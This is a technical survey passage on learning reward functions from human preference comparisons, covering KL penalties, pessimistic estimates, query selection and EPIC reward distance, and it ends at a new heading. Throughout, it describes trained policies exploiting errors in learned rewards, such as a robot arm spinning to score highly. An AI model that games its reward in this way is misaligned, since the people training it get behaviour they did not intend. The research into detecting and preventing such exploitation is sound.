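The guarantee weakens as β gets smaller. The formula for the best penalised policy implies that no ratio can exceed exp(2R/β). If R is 1 for both the true and the learned reward, this limit is 7.4 when β is 1, and an error of 0.02 causes a loss of at most 0.15. When β is 0.1, the limit is about 485 million, which makes the bound on the loss too large to be useful.

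Song and colleagues themselves warn that a small KL divergence still permits huge ratios between the two policies' probabilities. Suppose the reference policy gives some response once in 2.2 million answers and the trained policy once in a hundred. The ratio is about 22,000, but the KL divergence can be as low as 0.09, because the logarithm of the ratio is only about 10 and has a weight of 1% in the average. With rewards between 0 and 1, this response can lower the average reward by at most 0.01, but it still matters when one bad answer in a hundred is unacceptable.

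Their hybrid method, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss on the labelled comparisons and adds a KL penalty computed on the policy's own responses, which need no labels. In 2024 they tested it on summarising online posts, using two small language models with three runs each. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

| Model size (parameters) | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
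| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The hybrid also drifted less over five passes through the same data. Its win rate remained below that of PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose, which trains on a separate reward model. In a chat experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, DPO lowered the score on one benchmark from 8.10 to 7.75, while the hybrid scored 8.09. On another benchmark, both methods improved on the starting model, but the hybrid improved more.

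The theorem can't explain the size of these gains. A KL divergence of 49 means that a typical summary from the policy is about 10²¹ times as likely under that policy as under the reference policy, so any bound based on the largest such ratio is useless. But the theory correctly predicts that DPO drifts further, and limiting the drift helped in the experiment.

### Scoring by a low estimate

A KL penalty treats all unusual behaviour the same way, whether or not the comparisons determine its reward. *Pessimism* bases the degree of caution on the labels, using a low estimate of a behaviour's reward wherever the data leave that reward uncertain.

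The usual fit, the *maximum-likelihood* estimate, is the reward function that makes the labels most likely, regardless of how many labels support each value. Suppose C's true reward is −1 instead of −5, and fitted rewards must lie between −3 and 3. People compare A with B 10,000 times, but C with B only once. That one label has a 26.9% chance of favouring C. If it does, the best fit puts c at 3, well above A's 1, and the policy settles in C and loses 2 per step. The average loss is 0.54 per step, and a million more comparisons of A with B wouldn't reduce it.

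Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that labels follow Bradley-Terry. They prove that in a problem with only four actions, the policy that maximises the maximum-likelihood reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons people label. With pessimism, the loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. The fitted reward's error goes to zero on the kinds of pairs that people compare, but without pessimism the policy can choose an action whose reward those pairs barely constrain.

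Pessimism fixes this by keeping every reward function that explains the labels nearly as well as the best one, and scoring each policy by whichever of them rates it lowest. In the example, suppose it keeps those whose total cross-entropy loss is within 2 of the minimum. The 10,000 labels keep the value of a close to 1, with a minimum of about 0.95, while the single label allows c to be anywhere from −1.9 to 3. Because 0.95 is higher than −1.9, the policy with the best worst-case score stays in A.

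Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to whole trajectories and to reward functions of any form, including neural networks. To do about as well as some target policy, their method needs data that cover that policy and no other. As long as the true reward is among those kept, the score can't credit a policy with more than it deserves, so an overrated place like C no longer attracts the trained policy. Leaving out constants, the policy loss is at most

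C × κ × √(log(M/δ) / N)

N is the number of comparisons, M measures how many different reward functions the fit allows, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. C describes how well the data cover the target policy. κ is large when people's choices are nearly certain, because it is then hard to infer from the labels how much two returns differ. Under Bradley-Terry, κ is about 5 if returns differ by at most 1, and about 150 if they differ by up to 5. Since N must grow with the square of κ, the second case needs almost 900 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

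The theorem assumes that labels follow a known formula such as Bradley-Terry, that the reward model can represent the true reward, and that returns have known bounds. The basic version also assumes that the transition dynamics are known. If they have to be learned from the data, the data must also cover the target policy's transitions.

If a sixth of the trajectories come from an expert, no trajectory can be more than six times as likely under the expert as in the data. In the worst case, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to this ratio, so halving the expert's share doubles the number of comparisons. Poor trajectories are then mostly a waste of labels. But the theorem assumes that the program can find the policy with the best score wherever it starts, so it doesn't address the case for including clumsy behaviour.

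The method also guarantees a minimum level of performance. Comparisons show only differences in reward, so Zhan and colleagues score each policy relative to a reference distribution of trajectories. If that reference is the distribution of the data, the trained policy is, with high probability, at least as good as the average trajectory in the data. The guarantee for the traffic policy paired with imitated human driving had a similar form. Such a guarantee is reassuring when the data come from competent people, but of little use when half of the trajectories are random.

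Their coefficient can be much smaller than the largest probability ratio, because it depends only on the errors that the allowed reward functions can make. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three responses whose two features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Suppose people compare only the first two and the second is better by 1. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the third must be better by another 1, though nobody compared it. They use such cases to explain how DPO can improve a model while making both compared responses less likely, by moving probability to better responses outside the data. But this helps only if the reward has the assumed form, and the same kind of extrapolation made the Reacher arm spin.

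Pessimism takes a lot of computation. The program has to search for the least favourable reward function for every candidate policy, then find the policy that does best under its own least favourable function. Zhan and colleagues call this step computationally hard in general and suggest a looser version that turns the limit on reward functions into a penalty. Zhu and colleagues note that their formula may not work directly with neural networks. They suggest substitutes, including a penalty for leaving the reference policy, and regard their theorem as a justification for that penalty.

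Song and colleagues conjecture that a KL penalty can't give a meaningful guarantee from single-policy coverage alone, because it permits such large ratios. The example with three answers supports this conjecture. Pessimism would rule out C because its reward is uncertain, while a KL limit loose enough to allow the best policy also allows one that gives C in 16.5% of answers.

### Long trajectories and new prompts

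The ratios between the policy's action probabilities and the data's multiply over a trajectory. If a policy is twice as likely as the data to take each of ten actions, the whole trajectory is 1,024 times as likely. Zhan and colleagues construct worlds in which a coefficient of C per step becomes C to the power of the number of steps. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so a KL divergence of 49 corresponds to making each token only about 2.5 times as likely.

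Coverage of single steps is a much easier requirement to meet, but it is not enough when the data compare whole trajectories. Take places D and E again, with true rewards of 0 and 2, and suppose the data contain only DE and ED. Half of the data are in E at each step, so a policy that stays in E has a ratio of only 2 per step. But DE and ED have the same return whatever the two rewards are, so the labels contain no information about which place is better. Observing the reward at every step would show immediately that E is better. Zhan and colleagues prove that, with per-step coverage alone, some problems have a loss that no number of comparisons can remove.

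One way to avoid this is to have people compare two actions in the same state, judging each by the best outcome that could follow. Zhan and colleagues show that the data then need to cover the states the best policy visits, with a wide range of actions in each, and the ratios no longer multiply over the trajectory. This is harder for the labellers, who have to know what the best continuation would be. The result also assumes that the best action is rarely only slightly better than another.

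Keeping the policy close also does not address a change in the prompts. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and a finite coverage coefficient. It shows that the gap between a policy's average learned reward and its average true reward is at most the root-mean-square reward error on the training data multiplied by that coefficient. The coefficient is at most the product of two factors, one for the prompts and one for the policy.

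Suppose medical questions make up 10% of the prompts that people labelled but 50% of the prompts from users. The prompt factor is then √(0.5²/0.1 + 0.5²/0.9), or about 1.67. If the policy factor is 3, the product is 5, and a reward error of 0.02 becomes a gap of at most 0.1. Even if the policy had stayed identical to the reference policy, the gap could be as large as 0.033. The robot that learned to lift red cubes is an extreme case. It could keep exactly to the behaviour in its data and still fail when the larger cube was blue, because the data contained no such scene.

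Tang and colleagues average the squared ratio instead of taking its largest value, so rare responses count for less. In the example with three answers, a policy that gives C 5% of the time has a largest ratio of 50 but a root-mean-square ratio of only about 1.8. The root-mean-square ratio better describes the effect on the average reward, but it is less informative about the risk of a rare, very bad answer.

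They also examine how programs compute the penalty. Programs estimate the KL divergence from sampled responses and often cap the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's and the reference policy's probabilities, because a few extreme values would make training unstable. The resulting error doesn't disappear with more samples. With a cap of 5, a response that the policy gives 22,000 times as often as the reference policy gets no larger a penalty than one it gives 148 times as often. The cap therefore weakens the penalty on the responses that Song and colleagues warn about.

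### Staying close in practice

Averaging several reward models is much simpler than computing a worst case. McKinney and colleagues tried it in their grid world with an inner and an outer room, where frozen rewards had often failed with new policies. They trained five networks, each on its own random resample of the same comparisons, put their outputs on a common scale, and used the average as the reward. Every new policy then did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same as with a single network.

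Five networks tend to overestimate the values of different places in the outer room. If their errors were independent, averaging their outputs would cut the typical error by more than half, and a place would need high values from several networks to average higher than the inner room. In the experiment, the highest values in the outer room did fall.

But the average isn't a low estimate, and it can't remove an error that all five networks share. In Feeding, for example, five networks trained on resamples of the same data would probably all have learned the signed distance. McKinney and colleagues also caution that what helps in small experiments may not help in larger ones.

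When robots learn from fixed datasets, familiar steps can combine into unfamiliar trajectories. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with six numbered states. The data contain the routes 1–3–5, 1–4–6 and 2–4–5, among others, but not 1–4–5. The true reward for moving from 4 to 5 is 2, but the learned reward is 3. A policy that adds up the rewards of single steps then chooses 1–4–5 over the better route 1–3–5. Every step it takes is in the data, so a check on single steps would not detect the problem.

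The DTR method trains a policy to imitate the actions in the dataset, given the total predicted reward that followed them. When the policy is then given a high total as its target, it tends to follow the better recorded trajectories. A second training term favours actions with a high estimated future reward. Its weight rises steadily, so training first keeps the policy close to the dataset and only later pushes it towards improvements.

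Tu and colleagues tested this on nine datasets from three simulated robots, with preference labels from paid online workers. On a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, DTR averaged 82.9, compared with 77.4 for the best earlier method. The average was 79.6 with a constant weight on the second term and 67.5 with imitation alone. In these tests, a policy that stayed fairly close to the data did better than one that only imitated it. The paper's theorem concerns a pessimistic method like that of Zhan and colleagues, not the version of DTR used in the experiments.

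An explicit penalty worked less well for Tien and colleagues. They wanted to stop policies from straying from the reward's training data, as the spinning arm had done. A language model gives the exact probability of each response, but a robot's policy gives only the probabilities of its actions, and the states it reaches also depend on the world. They therefore trained a second network, a *discriminator*, to distinguish the reward's training data from the behaviour of a policy trained on that reward, and used its output to estimate the KL divergence. They subtracted this estimate from the learned reward, with weights of 0, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10.

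The penalty didn't help at any weight, and the policies got worse. Tien and colleagues conclude that the policy exploited the discriminator as well as the reward. This is plausible because the discriminator had learned from 50 trajectories of each kind and stayed frozen while the new policy trained. It could recognise how an earlier policy had departed from the data, but, as with the reward network, nothing constrained its output on behaviour that neither set contained.

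We can infer little from this failure about KL penalties in language models, where the program computes the ratio from the models' own probabilities. But it shows that a learned measure of closeness also needs training data with good coverage. Retraining the discriminator on the current policy's behaviour might have helped, without requiring new labels from people. Tien and colleagues didn't test this, though they expect that some other form of penalty could work.

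### When the intended behaviour lies outside the data

Keeping the policy close to the dataset works best when the dataset already contains the behavior people want. The scores reported by Tu and colleagues show how much worse the results are when it doesn't. One group of their datasets mixes expert trajectories with mediocre ones. Another contains trajectories recorded while a policy was learning, up to the point where it performed at a mediocre level.

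| Robot | Expert in data: imitation only | Expert in data: DTR | No expert: imitation only | No expert: DTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 108.0 | 109.7 | 51.1 | 80.8 |
| Hopper | 111.3 | 109.5 | 67.0 | 92.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 68.7 | 91.9 | 37.6 | 40.6 |

For the first two robots, imitation alone did about as well as DTR when the data included expert trajectories, and far worse when it didn't. HalfCheetah doesn't fit this pattern. Tu and colleagues say that a policy with little ability to combine parts of different trajectories can make only limited improvements on mediocre data. The same limitation also protects it from routes like 1–4–5.

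A strict limit on how far the policy can move from the data would have prevented some of the successes of broad datasets. For example, T-REX's new HalfCheetah policy went much further than any of its training trajectories. The same problem arises with place H, which has a true reward of 4. If no comparison includes H, a pessimistic method gives it a low score, and the policy stays in A.

With a KL penalty, how often the trained policy gives a response depends on how often the reference policy already gives it. Suppose the reference policy gives an excellent response once in 1,000 answers, and its learned reward is 1 higher than that of every other response. By the formula for the best penalised policy, the trained policy gives it 0.3% of the time when β is 1, 13% when β is 0.2 and 96% when β is 0.1. If the reference policy gives it only once in a million answers, a β of 0.1 raises it to only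 2%.

The calculation is the same if the response is bad and the reward model has overrated it by 1. A β low enough to make a rare excellent response common does the same for a rare overrated one. The penalty and the fixed dataset provide no way to distinguish the two, so someone has to label what the policy produces at the lower β.

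## Whether new or better-chosen comparisons repair a wrong reward

Labelling the current policy's behaviour should lower any reward that is too high. This seemed to happen in the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, where policies exploited reward errors only briefly while labelling continued, and persistently only when the reward was frozen. Tien and colleagues tried the same remedy on rewards that pass held-out tests but still mislead a policy, and it didn't work.

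### Fifty rounds of new comparisons

Their experiment began with a reward fitted to the original comparisons and a policy trained on that reward. In each round they recorded ten trajectories from the newest policy, compared these with one another and with the original trajectories, and added the results to the dataset. Then they trained the existing reward network for ten more passes through the data and the existing policy for 100 more iterations. After 50 rounds, test error was very low, but the policy's true return and success rate were still poor.

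Perhaps the original comparisons outnumbered the new ones. Ten new trajectories form 45 pairs among themselves, plus ten pairs with each original trajectory, so the share of new comparisons depends on the size of the original dataset. The table shows this share for the three sizes in the paper.

| Original trajectories | Original comparisons | New comparisons per round | New share after 1 round | New share after 50 rounds |
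|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 780 | 445 | 36% | 97% |
| 120 | 7,140 | 1,245 | 15% | 90% |
| 324 | 52,326 | 3,285 | 6% | 76% |

In the Atari runs with the largest budget, 93% of the labels came after training started. A shortage of new comparisons could explain slow progress in the early rounds, but it probably wouldn't explain a failure after 50 rounds.

Even a small share of these comparisons should have had a large effect. In Reacher, the spinning arm had a learned return of 45.0, compared with 3.4 for the successful policy. A label favouring the successful policy then adds a loss of about 42, whereas a reward that scored the two equally would add only 0.69. If a sixth of the 324 original trajectories came from the noise-free expert, the first round would include 540 such pairs. They would make up 1% of the dataset but raise the average loss by about 0.4, so lowering the reward for spinning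 would greatly improve the fit.

The policy may therefore have lost its first exploit and found another, just as the policy in the six-place world moved from C to F. A robot arm has far more than six behaviors to try. Recording what the policy does in each round would be an easy way to check this conjecture. If it finds a new exploit each time, that would mean the corrections work but are too slow, whereas repeating the same one would mean the network isn't learning from the labels.

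The second outcome could come from fine-tuning, because Tien and colleagues kept training a reward network that had already learned the wrong features and a policy that had already learned to exploit them. Christiano and colleagues had a similar worry when they collected a quarter of their labels before training the policy. Nobody seems to have tested whether retraining the reward network from random weights in each round, and training a new policy on it, would change the result.

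Tien and colleagues tested the effect of the input features, but only with fixed data. Removing distractors helped greatly in Reacher, and adding an input that indicated successful scratching helped in Itch Scratching. If the network can't infer from its inputs whether the robot has scratched, comparisons of the newest policy may not fix that. But distractors alone can't explain why the Atari experiments went better, because those reward networks learned from screen images, which are full of irrelevant detail.

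The tasks also differ in the actions they allow, which might matter more. An Atari player chooses among a few buttons and can't take actions far more extreme than those in the data, while the arm can spin far faster than it did in the data. The Atari comparisons also used clips of 25 steps, while Tien and colleagues compared whole trajectories, which leaves more freedom in how the fit divides credit among the steps. Both explanations are untested. The evidence that the task matters comes from fixed data, where HalfCheetah, which has one dominant feature, gave good rewards and Itch Scratching did not.

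Tien and colleagues describe their experiment as preliminary, and it doesn't show that online feedback fails. Its result is also closer to the Atari result than it looks. Some of the Atari rewards misled new policies once Ibarz and colleagues froze them, so labelling had kept the rewards from misleading the original policies without making the rewards correct. In the 50-round experiment, labelling did neither.

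### Disagreement, uncertainty and information

Tien and colleagues labelled every available pair. This is rarely practical when people do the labelling, so the program has to choose which pairs to show them.

The simplest rule for choosing pairs to label is to pick them at random. Another is *ensemble disagreement*, which trains several reward networks from different starting weights and selects the pairs on which their predictions of a person's preference vary most. A third rule uses *entropy*, which measures how unpredictable a label is and is highest, at 0.693, when both answers are equally likely. A fourth uses *information gain*, the amount by which a label is expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward. With an ensemble, one can estimate information gain as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions.

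Suppose three networks predict the probability that a person will prefer the first segment:

| Situation | Predictions | Variance | Entropy of the average | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The networks disagree | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.107 | 0.693 | 0.245 |
| They agree on a tie | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| They agree and are wrong | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0 | 0.199 | 0 |

Entropy scores the first two pairs the same, although by this estimate only the first is worth asking about. The third pair is the most useful for repairing the reward, but every rule in the table ranks it last or joint last. Networks that have all learned to reward spinning would agree on this pair. Choosing at random from the current policy's behaviour would at least sometimes include the spinning arm.

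In 2017, Christiano and colleagues selected pairs by disagreement, which they called a crude approximation, and found that it made performance worse in some tasks. Hu and colleagues observe that elaborate selection often does little better than random choice, citing two studies, one of which is the 2018 Atari work of Ibarz and colleagues.

Lee and colleagues later got a more favourable result when they tested several selection rules on a simulated four-legged robot, with ten runs per rule. Since finding the best set of pairs is computationally intractable, the program first drew a large batch at random and then selected from it. Selecting by either disagreement or entropy gave better policies than random choice. A rule that spread the selected pairs as evenly as possible over the batch did no better than random choice and took longer to compute.

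The uncertain pairs also contained more ties. In a test limited to 2,000 questions, with a simulated labeller who marked close pairs as equal, the uncertainty rules therefore received fewer clear preferences than the others, but they still produced the best policies. Allowing ties also worked better on this robot than forcing a choice on every pair. This fits the hotel recommendation experiments, where the model learned from ties which differences to ignore.

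The timing of the questions mattered less. Lee and colleagues compared asking a constant number of questions per session with increasing or decreasing the number during training, and found no big gain from either change in most of their tasks.

Choosing comparisons on which reward networks disagree sometimes helps, but often it doesn't, partly because of the pool of behaviour they are chosen from. QPA used a single reward network and chose at random from recent trajectories, yet it beat PEBBLE, which used three networks to measure disagreement. *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset* (2026) attributes the failure of many selection rules to outdated behaviour that the current policy would be unlikely to produce. Its method, PoLiCER, uses the policy's own probabilities to choose what people compare. Recency only approximates how likely the current policy is to produce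 a behaviour, since a policy can change quickly and can also return to something it did long ago.

### Comparisons just beyond the current policy

If the pool is limited to current behaviour, the next policy update may produce behaviour outside what people have labelled. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that reward errors on this nearby behaviour do the most damage because they determine how the policy changes next. In their experiments, reward models trained on a fixed set of comparisons reliably judged trajectories similar to those in the set but did badly on the new ones that the policy produced as it explored.

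Zhu, Liu and colleagues' method, Proximal Policy Exploration, has two parts. The first sends the policy into regions that are close to its current behaviour but rare in the comparisons. The second chooses a mixture of pairs for labelling, some from familiar behaviour and some from the newly explored regions. On continuous control tasks, the method used labels and interaction with the environment more efficiently than the methods they compared it with.

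Zhu, Liu and colleagues add behaviour that the policy might reach next. Hu and colleagues' policies got worse when a fifth of the comparisons came from the whole store of trajectories, most of which the policy had left behind, so the two results need not conflict. In the six-place world, the policy had settled in A, and the learned reward for H, the best place, was far too low. Exploring near A produces comparisons that raise H's learned reward if H is next to A, but probably doesn't if the policy has to cross C and F to get there.

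Ni and colleagues instead steer the policy towards positions covered by the preference data. They give each position a bonus equal to the density of the preference data there divided by the density of the policy's own experience, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weight on the bonus shrinks exponentially, so it mainly affects early training. Steering the policy this way gives people more useful segments to compare, but it works best when the preference data already include the positions worth visiting.

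The variety of behaviour before the first label also matters, because selection rules can only choose from behaviour already collected. PEBBLE, by Lee and colleagues, first trains the policy to visit as many different states as it can, with no task reward. Driss and colleagues do the same for each policy in their population.

### Choosing questions inside a fixed dataset

When nobody can run the policy, the program can still choose which recorded trajectories people compare. In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that choosing them by disagreement between reward networks may waste questions on states that no good policy would visit, so they choose by estimated future reward instead.

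The program trains several reward functions on resampled labels, and for each of them a *value function*, which estimates the total reward that will follow from a state. It then looks for two trajectories on which two value functions differ most about the gap. If V₁ and V₂ are the value functions and τ₁ and τ₂ the trajectories, it maximises

|(V₁(τ₁) − V₂(τ₁)) − (V₁(τ₂) − V₂(τ₂))|

Suppose V₁ gives the two trajectories values of 10 and 3, while V₂ gives them 4 and 5. V₁ − V₂ is 6 for the first trajectory and −2 for the second, so the score is |6 − (−2)| = 8. A label will favour one of the functions, because V₁ ranks the first trajectory higher and V₂ ranks the second higher. If V₂ gives 4 and −3 instead, V₁ − V₂ is 6 for both trajectories and the score is 0. Both functions then put the first trajectory ahead by 7, so a label wouldn't help to choose between them.

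OPRIDE then uses the learned reward cautiously, lowering the discount factor where the value estimates vary most. A reward of 1 per step forever is worth 100 with a discount factor of 0.99 but only 10 with 0.9, so a state can't become attractive merely because the program overrates what comes long after it. Yang and colleagues assume in their theory that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Under that assumption, a lower factor can only reduce an estimate. With negative rewards, it would make a bad future look better.

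The theoretical version of the method keeps every return function that fits the labels well, finds the best policy for each under a pessimistic estimate, and collects comparisons of the two policies whose values are most uncertain. Its guarantee assumes Bradley-Terry labels and return functions of limited complexity. The method may need fewer comparisons because it only has to choose between plausible value functions for the best policy, and there are often far fewer of these than plausible rewards.

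Yang and colleagues report strong results with as few as ten questions on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. QPA needed 100 labels even for a simple walking task, though the two figures aren't comparable. A method that learns from fixed data also has recorded behaviour to learn from, and its policy stays fairly close to that behaviour. Ten answers then only need to show which of the recorded behaviour people want, rather than correct the reward wherever an unconstrained policy might go.

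The same limit applies to IMPEC, the method that Chen and colleagues tested on the glass of water. Better-chosen comparisons can include the rare trajectory in which the water stays still but the task fails, or the water moves but the task succeeds, only if someone recorded one.

### Starting from biased comparisons

A developer often has a large set of old comparisons and can collect only a small set of new ones. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies how to combine the two sets when the old labels come from a non-expert.

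For this rater, β measures how consistently they choose the trajectory they consider better, and λ measures how close their idea of the reward is to the true reward. A careful rater with the wrong idea of the reward has a high β and a low λ, so their labels are consistent but misleading.

The method, PSPL, uses the old comparisons to form a probability distribution over possible rewards and over how the world responds to actions. In each new round it draws two guesses from this distribution, each covering both the reward and the world's responses. It works out the best policy for each guess, runs both policies once, asks the rater which trajectory is better, and updates the distribution with the answer. After the last round, it outputs the best policy for the most probable guess.

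Drawing guesses of the reward at random solves the problem with H. Suppose the policies choose only between A, whose reward is known to be 1, and H, whose estimated reward is −2 with a standard deviation of 4. A policy that maximises the estimate never visits H. But a random draw for H exceeds 1 about 23% of the time, so at least one of the two policies goes there in 40% of rounds. After five rounds, the chance that a policy has visited H is 92%. Agnihotri and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, their method visits every reachable combination of state and action repeatedly. That includes visits to C, which are acceptable in a simulator but perhaps not elsewhere.

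Their main theorem covers a finite world in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It assumes that every state is reachable, that the rater follows Bradley-Terry on their own idea of the reward, and that β is high enough. With high probability, the expected gap in true return between the best policy and the final one is then at most roughly

√(δ × S² × A × H³ / K)

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the number of steps in a trajectory, K is the number of online rounds, and constants and logarithms are left out. Four times as many rounds halve the bound. The old comparisons enter through δ, which depends on their number N and on a limit γ on how often the rater picks the worse trajectory:

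δ = 2 exp(−N(1 + γ)²) + exp(−N(1 − γ)³/4)

With 100 old comparisons, a γ of 0.5 reduces the bound to about a fifth of its value at δ = 1, but a γ of 0.9 barely reduces it. Bad old labels therefore contribute little, and the improvement has to come mainly from the online rounds.

The formula has no separate term for what the old trajectories cover. Agnihotri and colleagues write that poor coverage makes the bound worse, but N and γ don't reflect whether the comparisons included H. A hundred perfectly labelled comparisons of A with B contain no information about H. The improvement with more online rounds is easier to believe than an exponential improvement with old comparisons regardless of what they cover.

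The exact calculation is too hard in practice, so PSPL approximates the random draws by refitting the model on randomly weighted data. In two small test problems, RiverSwim and MountainCar, it ended closer to the best policy than two earlier online methods. Only one of those is a fair baseline, because the other cannot use the 1,000 old comparisons and started without them. PSPL also beat DPO and a related method that learned from the fixed comparisons alone. Increasing the number of old comparisons or the rater's competence improved the results substantially, even for a rater of middling consistency.

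They also applied the method to image generation, using a dataset of over 500,000 human comparisons of images, and obtained higher final rewards than the fair opponent. The theorem, though, assumes that the features are known, so it doesn't address the difficulty in Tien and colleagues' harder tasks. Exploration can break a correlation between size and colour by finding a large blue cube, but it can't reveal whether a spoon is full if the program's inputs don't show the food.

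### Repairing the reward for one policy or for all of them

QPA and Proximal Policy Exploration are designed to learn a reward that is accurate in the states the policy visits now or will soon visit. If people want to freeze the reward and use it to train other policies, it has to be accurate in many more states.

A locally good reward can even be more helpful than the true one. In Hu and colleagues' small navigation task, the reward learned from recent segments penalised detours more strictly than the true reward, which gave the policy clearer guidance. When labelling continued throughout training, policies for several simulated robots often learned faster with the learned reward than with the true one, and a four-legged robot ended up running better. Hu and colleagues suggest that the learned reward had come to reflect the longer-term consequences of each step.

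But a learned reward that works for one policy may fail for another. After two rounds of correction in the six-place world, the learned rewards were 1 for A, 0 for B, −1 for G and −2 for H. The true rewards of G and H are −3 and 4. The only harm to a policy that can stay in A is that it misses the higher reward at H. If someone closes off A and B and trains a new policy on the same learned reward, that policy goes to G and earns 7 less per step than it would at H.

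The same split appeared in a real learning problem, the HalfCheetah experiment with different training budgets, which produced better samplers and worse relearners. So a method's success with its own policy is not evidence that it has repaired the reward for other policies. Hu and colleagues showed that mixing in older behaviour harms the sampler when labels are scarce, but they didn't train new policies on the frozen rewards, and a relearner might have benefited enough from the older comparisons to justify including them.

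### Splitting one budget

One experiment could measure both that drawback and that benefit. It would assign 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of 2,000 labels to a broad pool of trajectories from many policies, ranging from random to expert, and the rest to the sampler's latest trajectories. For each split, the experimenters would learn ten rewards and record how well each sampler does on the true reward. They would then freeze the rewards and train five relearners on each from random weights. The labelling rule, the reward network and the total amount of training would stay the same.

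The experiment should use at least HalfCheetah, where broad fixed data was sometimes enough, and Reacher, where it failed. Each split should be run once with the reward network fine-tuned between rounds and once with it retrained from scratch. Comparing these runs would also test one explanation for the failure after 50 rounds. Further Reacher runs without the distractor features would show whether online comparisons have any benefit that better-chosen inputs can't provide.

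If labels on current behaviour repair the reward only in the region around the sampler, the sampler will do best with little broad data and the relearners with more. If both do best with the same split, the distinction matters less than the HalfCheetah results suggest. If every split fails in Reacher until the distractors are removed, a lack of broad data or online feedback was not the cause of the failure there. The most worrying result would be good samplers and bad relearners at every split, because most published tests score only the sampler, and all of those rewards would pass.

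## How to tell whether the intended reward was recovered

Someone may want only a good sampler. A company that needs one robot for one warehouse can train the policy, check how it behaves there, and delete the reward function. Errors in the reward then matter only if the policy encounters them.

McKinney and colleagues deny that such a method has learned a reward. They see its reward function as at most a helpful inductive bias that steers learning towards good solutions. They want a reward that people can reuse, for example to train a policy with a stronger algorithm or a different kind of network.

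The world can also change after training. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a learned reward that correctly ranks place A highest but ranks C, the worst place, above B. Nobody notices the error until A becomes unreachable and the policy goes to C.

### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

The held-out test takes the least work because it requires neither policy training nor the true reward, but its data usually has the same gaps as the training data.

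The score is also an average over pairs. If one test pair in a thousand shows some exploit, a reward that gets all of those pairs wrong loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, yet a policy trained on it may do nothing but that exploit. A slightly more accurate reward can even produce a worse policy. In Tien and colleagues' experiments with labelling errors, some rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than rewards with 98.5% that had learned from less data.

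The policy trained on the reward is a better source of test pairs. In Reacher, comparing the spinning arm with a successful one would have exposed the error at once. But this test takes more work, because someone has to train a policy and label its behaviour.

### EPIC distance

Gleave and colleagues proposed comparing two reward functions directly, without training a policy. Their measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance, takes three steps to calculate.

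The first step removes potential shaping, the change that adds a number for the state a step leads to and subtracts one for the state it leaves. Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′, and let γ be the discount factor. Draw two states X and X′ and an action U at random. The adjusted reward is

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, U, X′) − R(s, U, X′) − γR(X, U, X′)]

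If shaping raises the number for s′, then R(s, a, s′) goes up and γR(s′, U, X′) goes down by the same amount, so the changes cancel. The second term in the brackets cancels changes to the number for s in the same way, and the third removes any added constant.

The second step draws transitions from a chosen *coverage distribution*, such as the steps that some policy takes, and calculates both functions' adjusted rewards for each transition. The third step finds the correlation ρ between the two lists of numbers and converts it into a distance:

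√((1 − ρ)/2)

This distance between two rewards is 0 when they are perfectly correlated, 0.71 when they are uncorrelated and 1 when they are exact opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the distance. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that a distance must ignore such changes because they leave the optimal policies the same.

Suppose the learned rewards for A, B and C are 1, 0 and 3, and the true rewards are 1, 0 and −5. The reward depends only on the place chosen, so the first step only subtracts a constant. If A and B share the rest of the coverage distribution equally, the distance depends on how often C occurs in it.

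| Share of C | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| 1% | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| One third | −0.88 | 0.97 |

A little of C goes a long way because its rewards are so extreme, but with none at all the two functions look identical.

Gleave and colleagues built a similar trap in a simulated maze, where a moving point has to get round a wall to reach a goal. Their Mirage reward equals the true one everywhere except near a remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. They measured how far Mirage, a reward learned from preferences and a reward learned from expert demonstrations each were from the true reward, using transitions from a random policy, an expert and a mixture of the two. They then trained new policies on all three rewards.

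| Reward | Distance: random policy | Distance: expert | Distance: mixture | True return of new policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Policies trained on the true reward had a return of −5.2. For the two learned rewards, the distance predicted the outcome with each of the three distributions. For Mirage, it did so only with the mixture, because the expert never goes near the remote spot and the random policy rarely reaches it. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommended a broad coverage distribution.

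### When the larger network looked better

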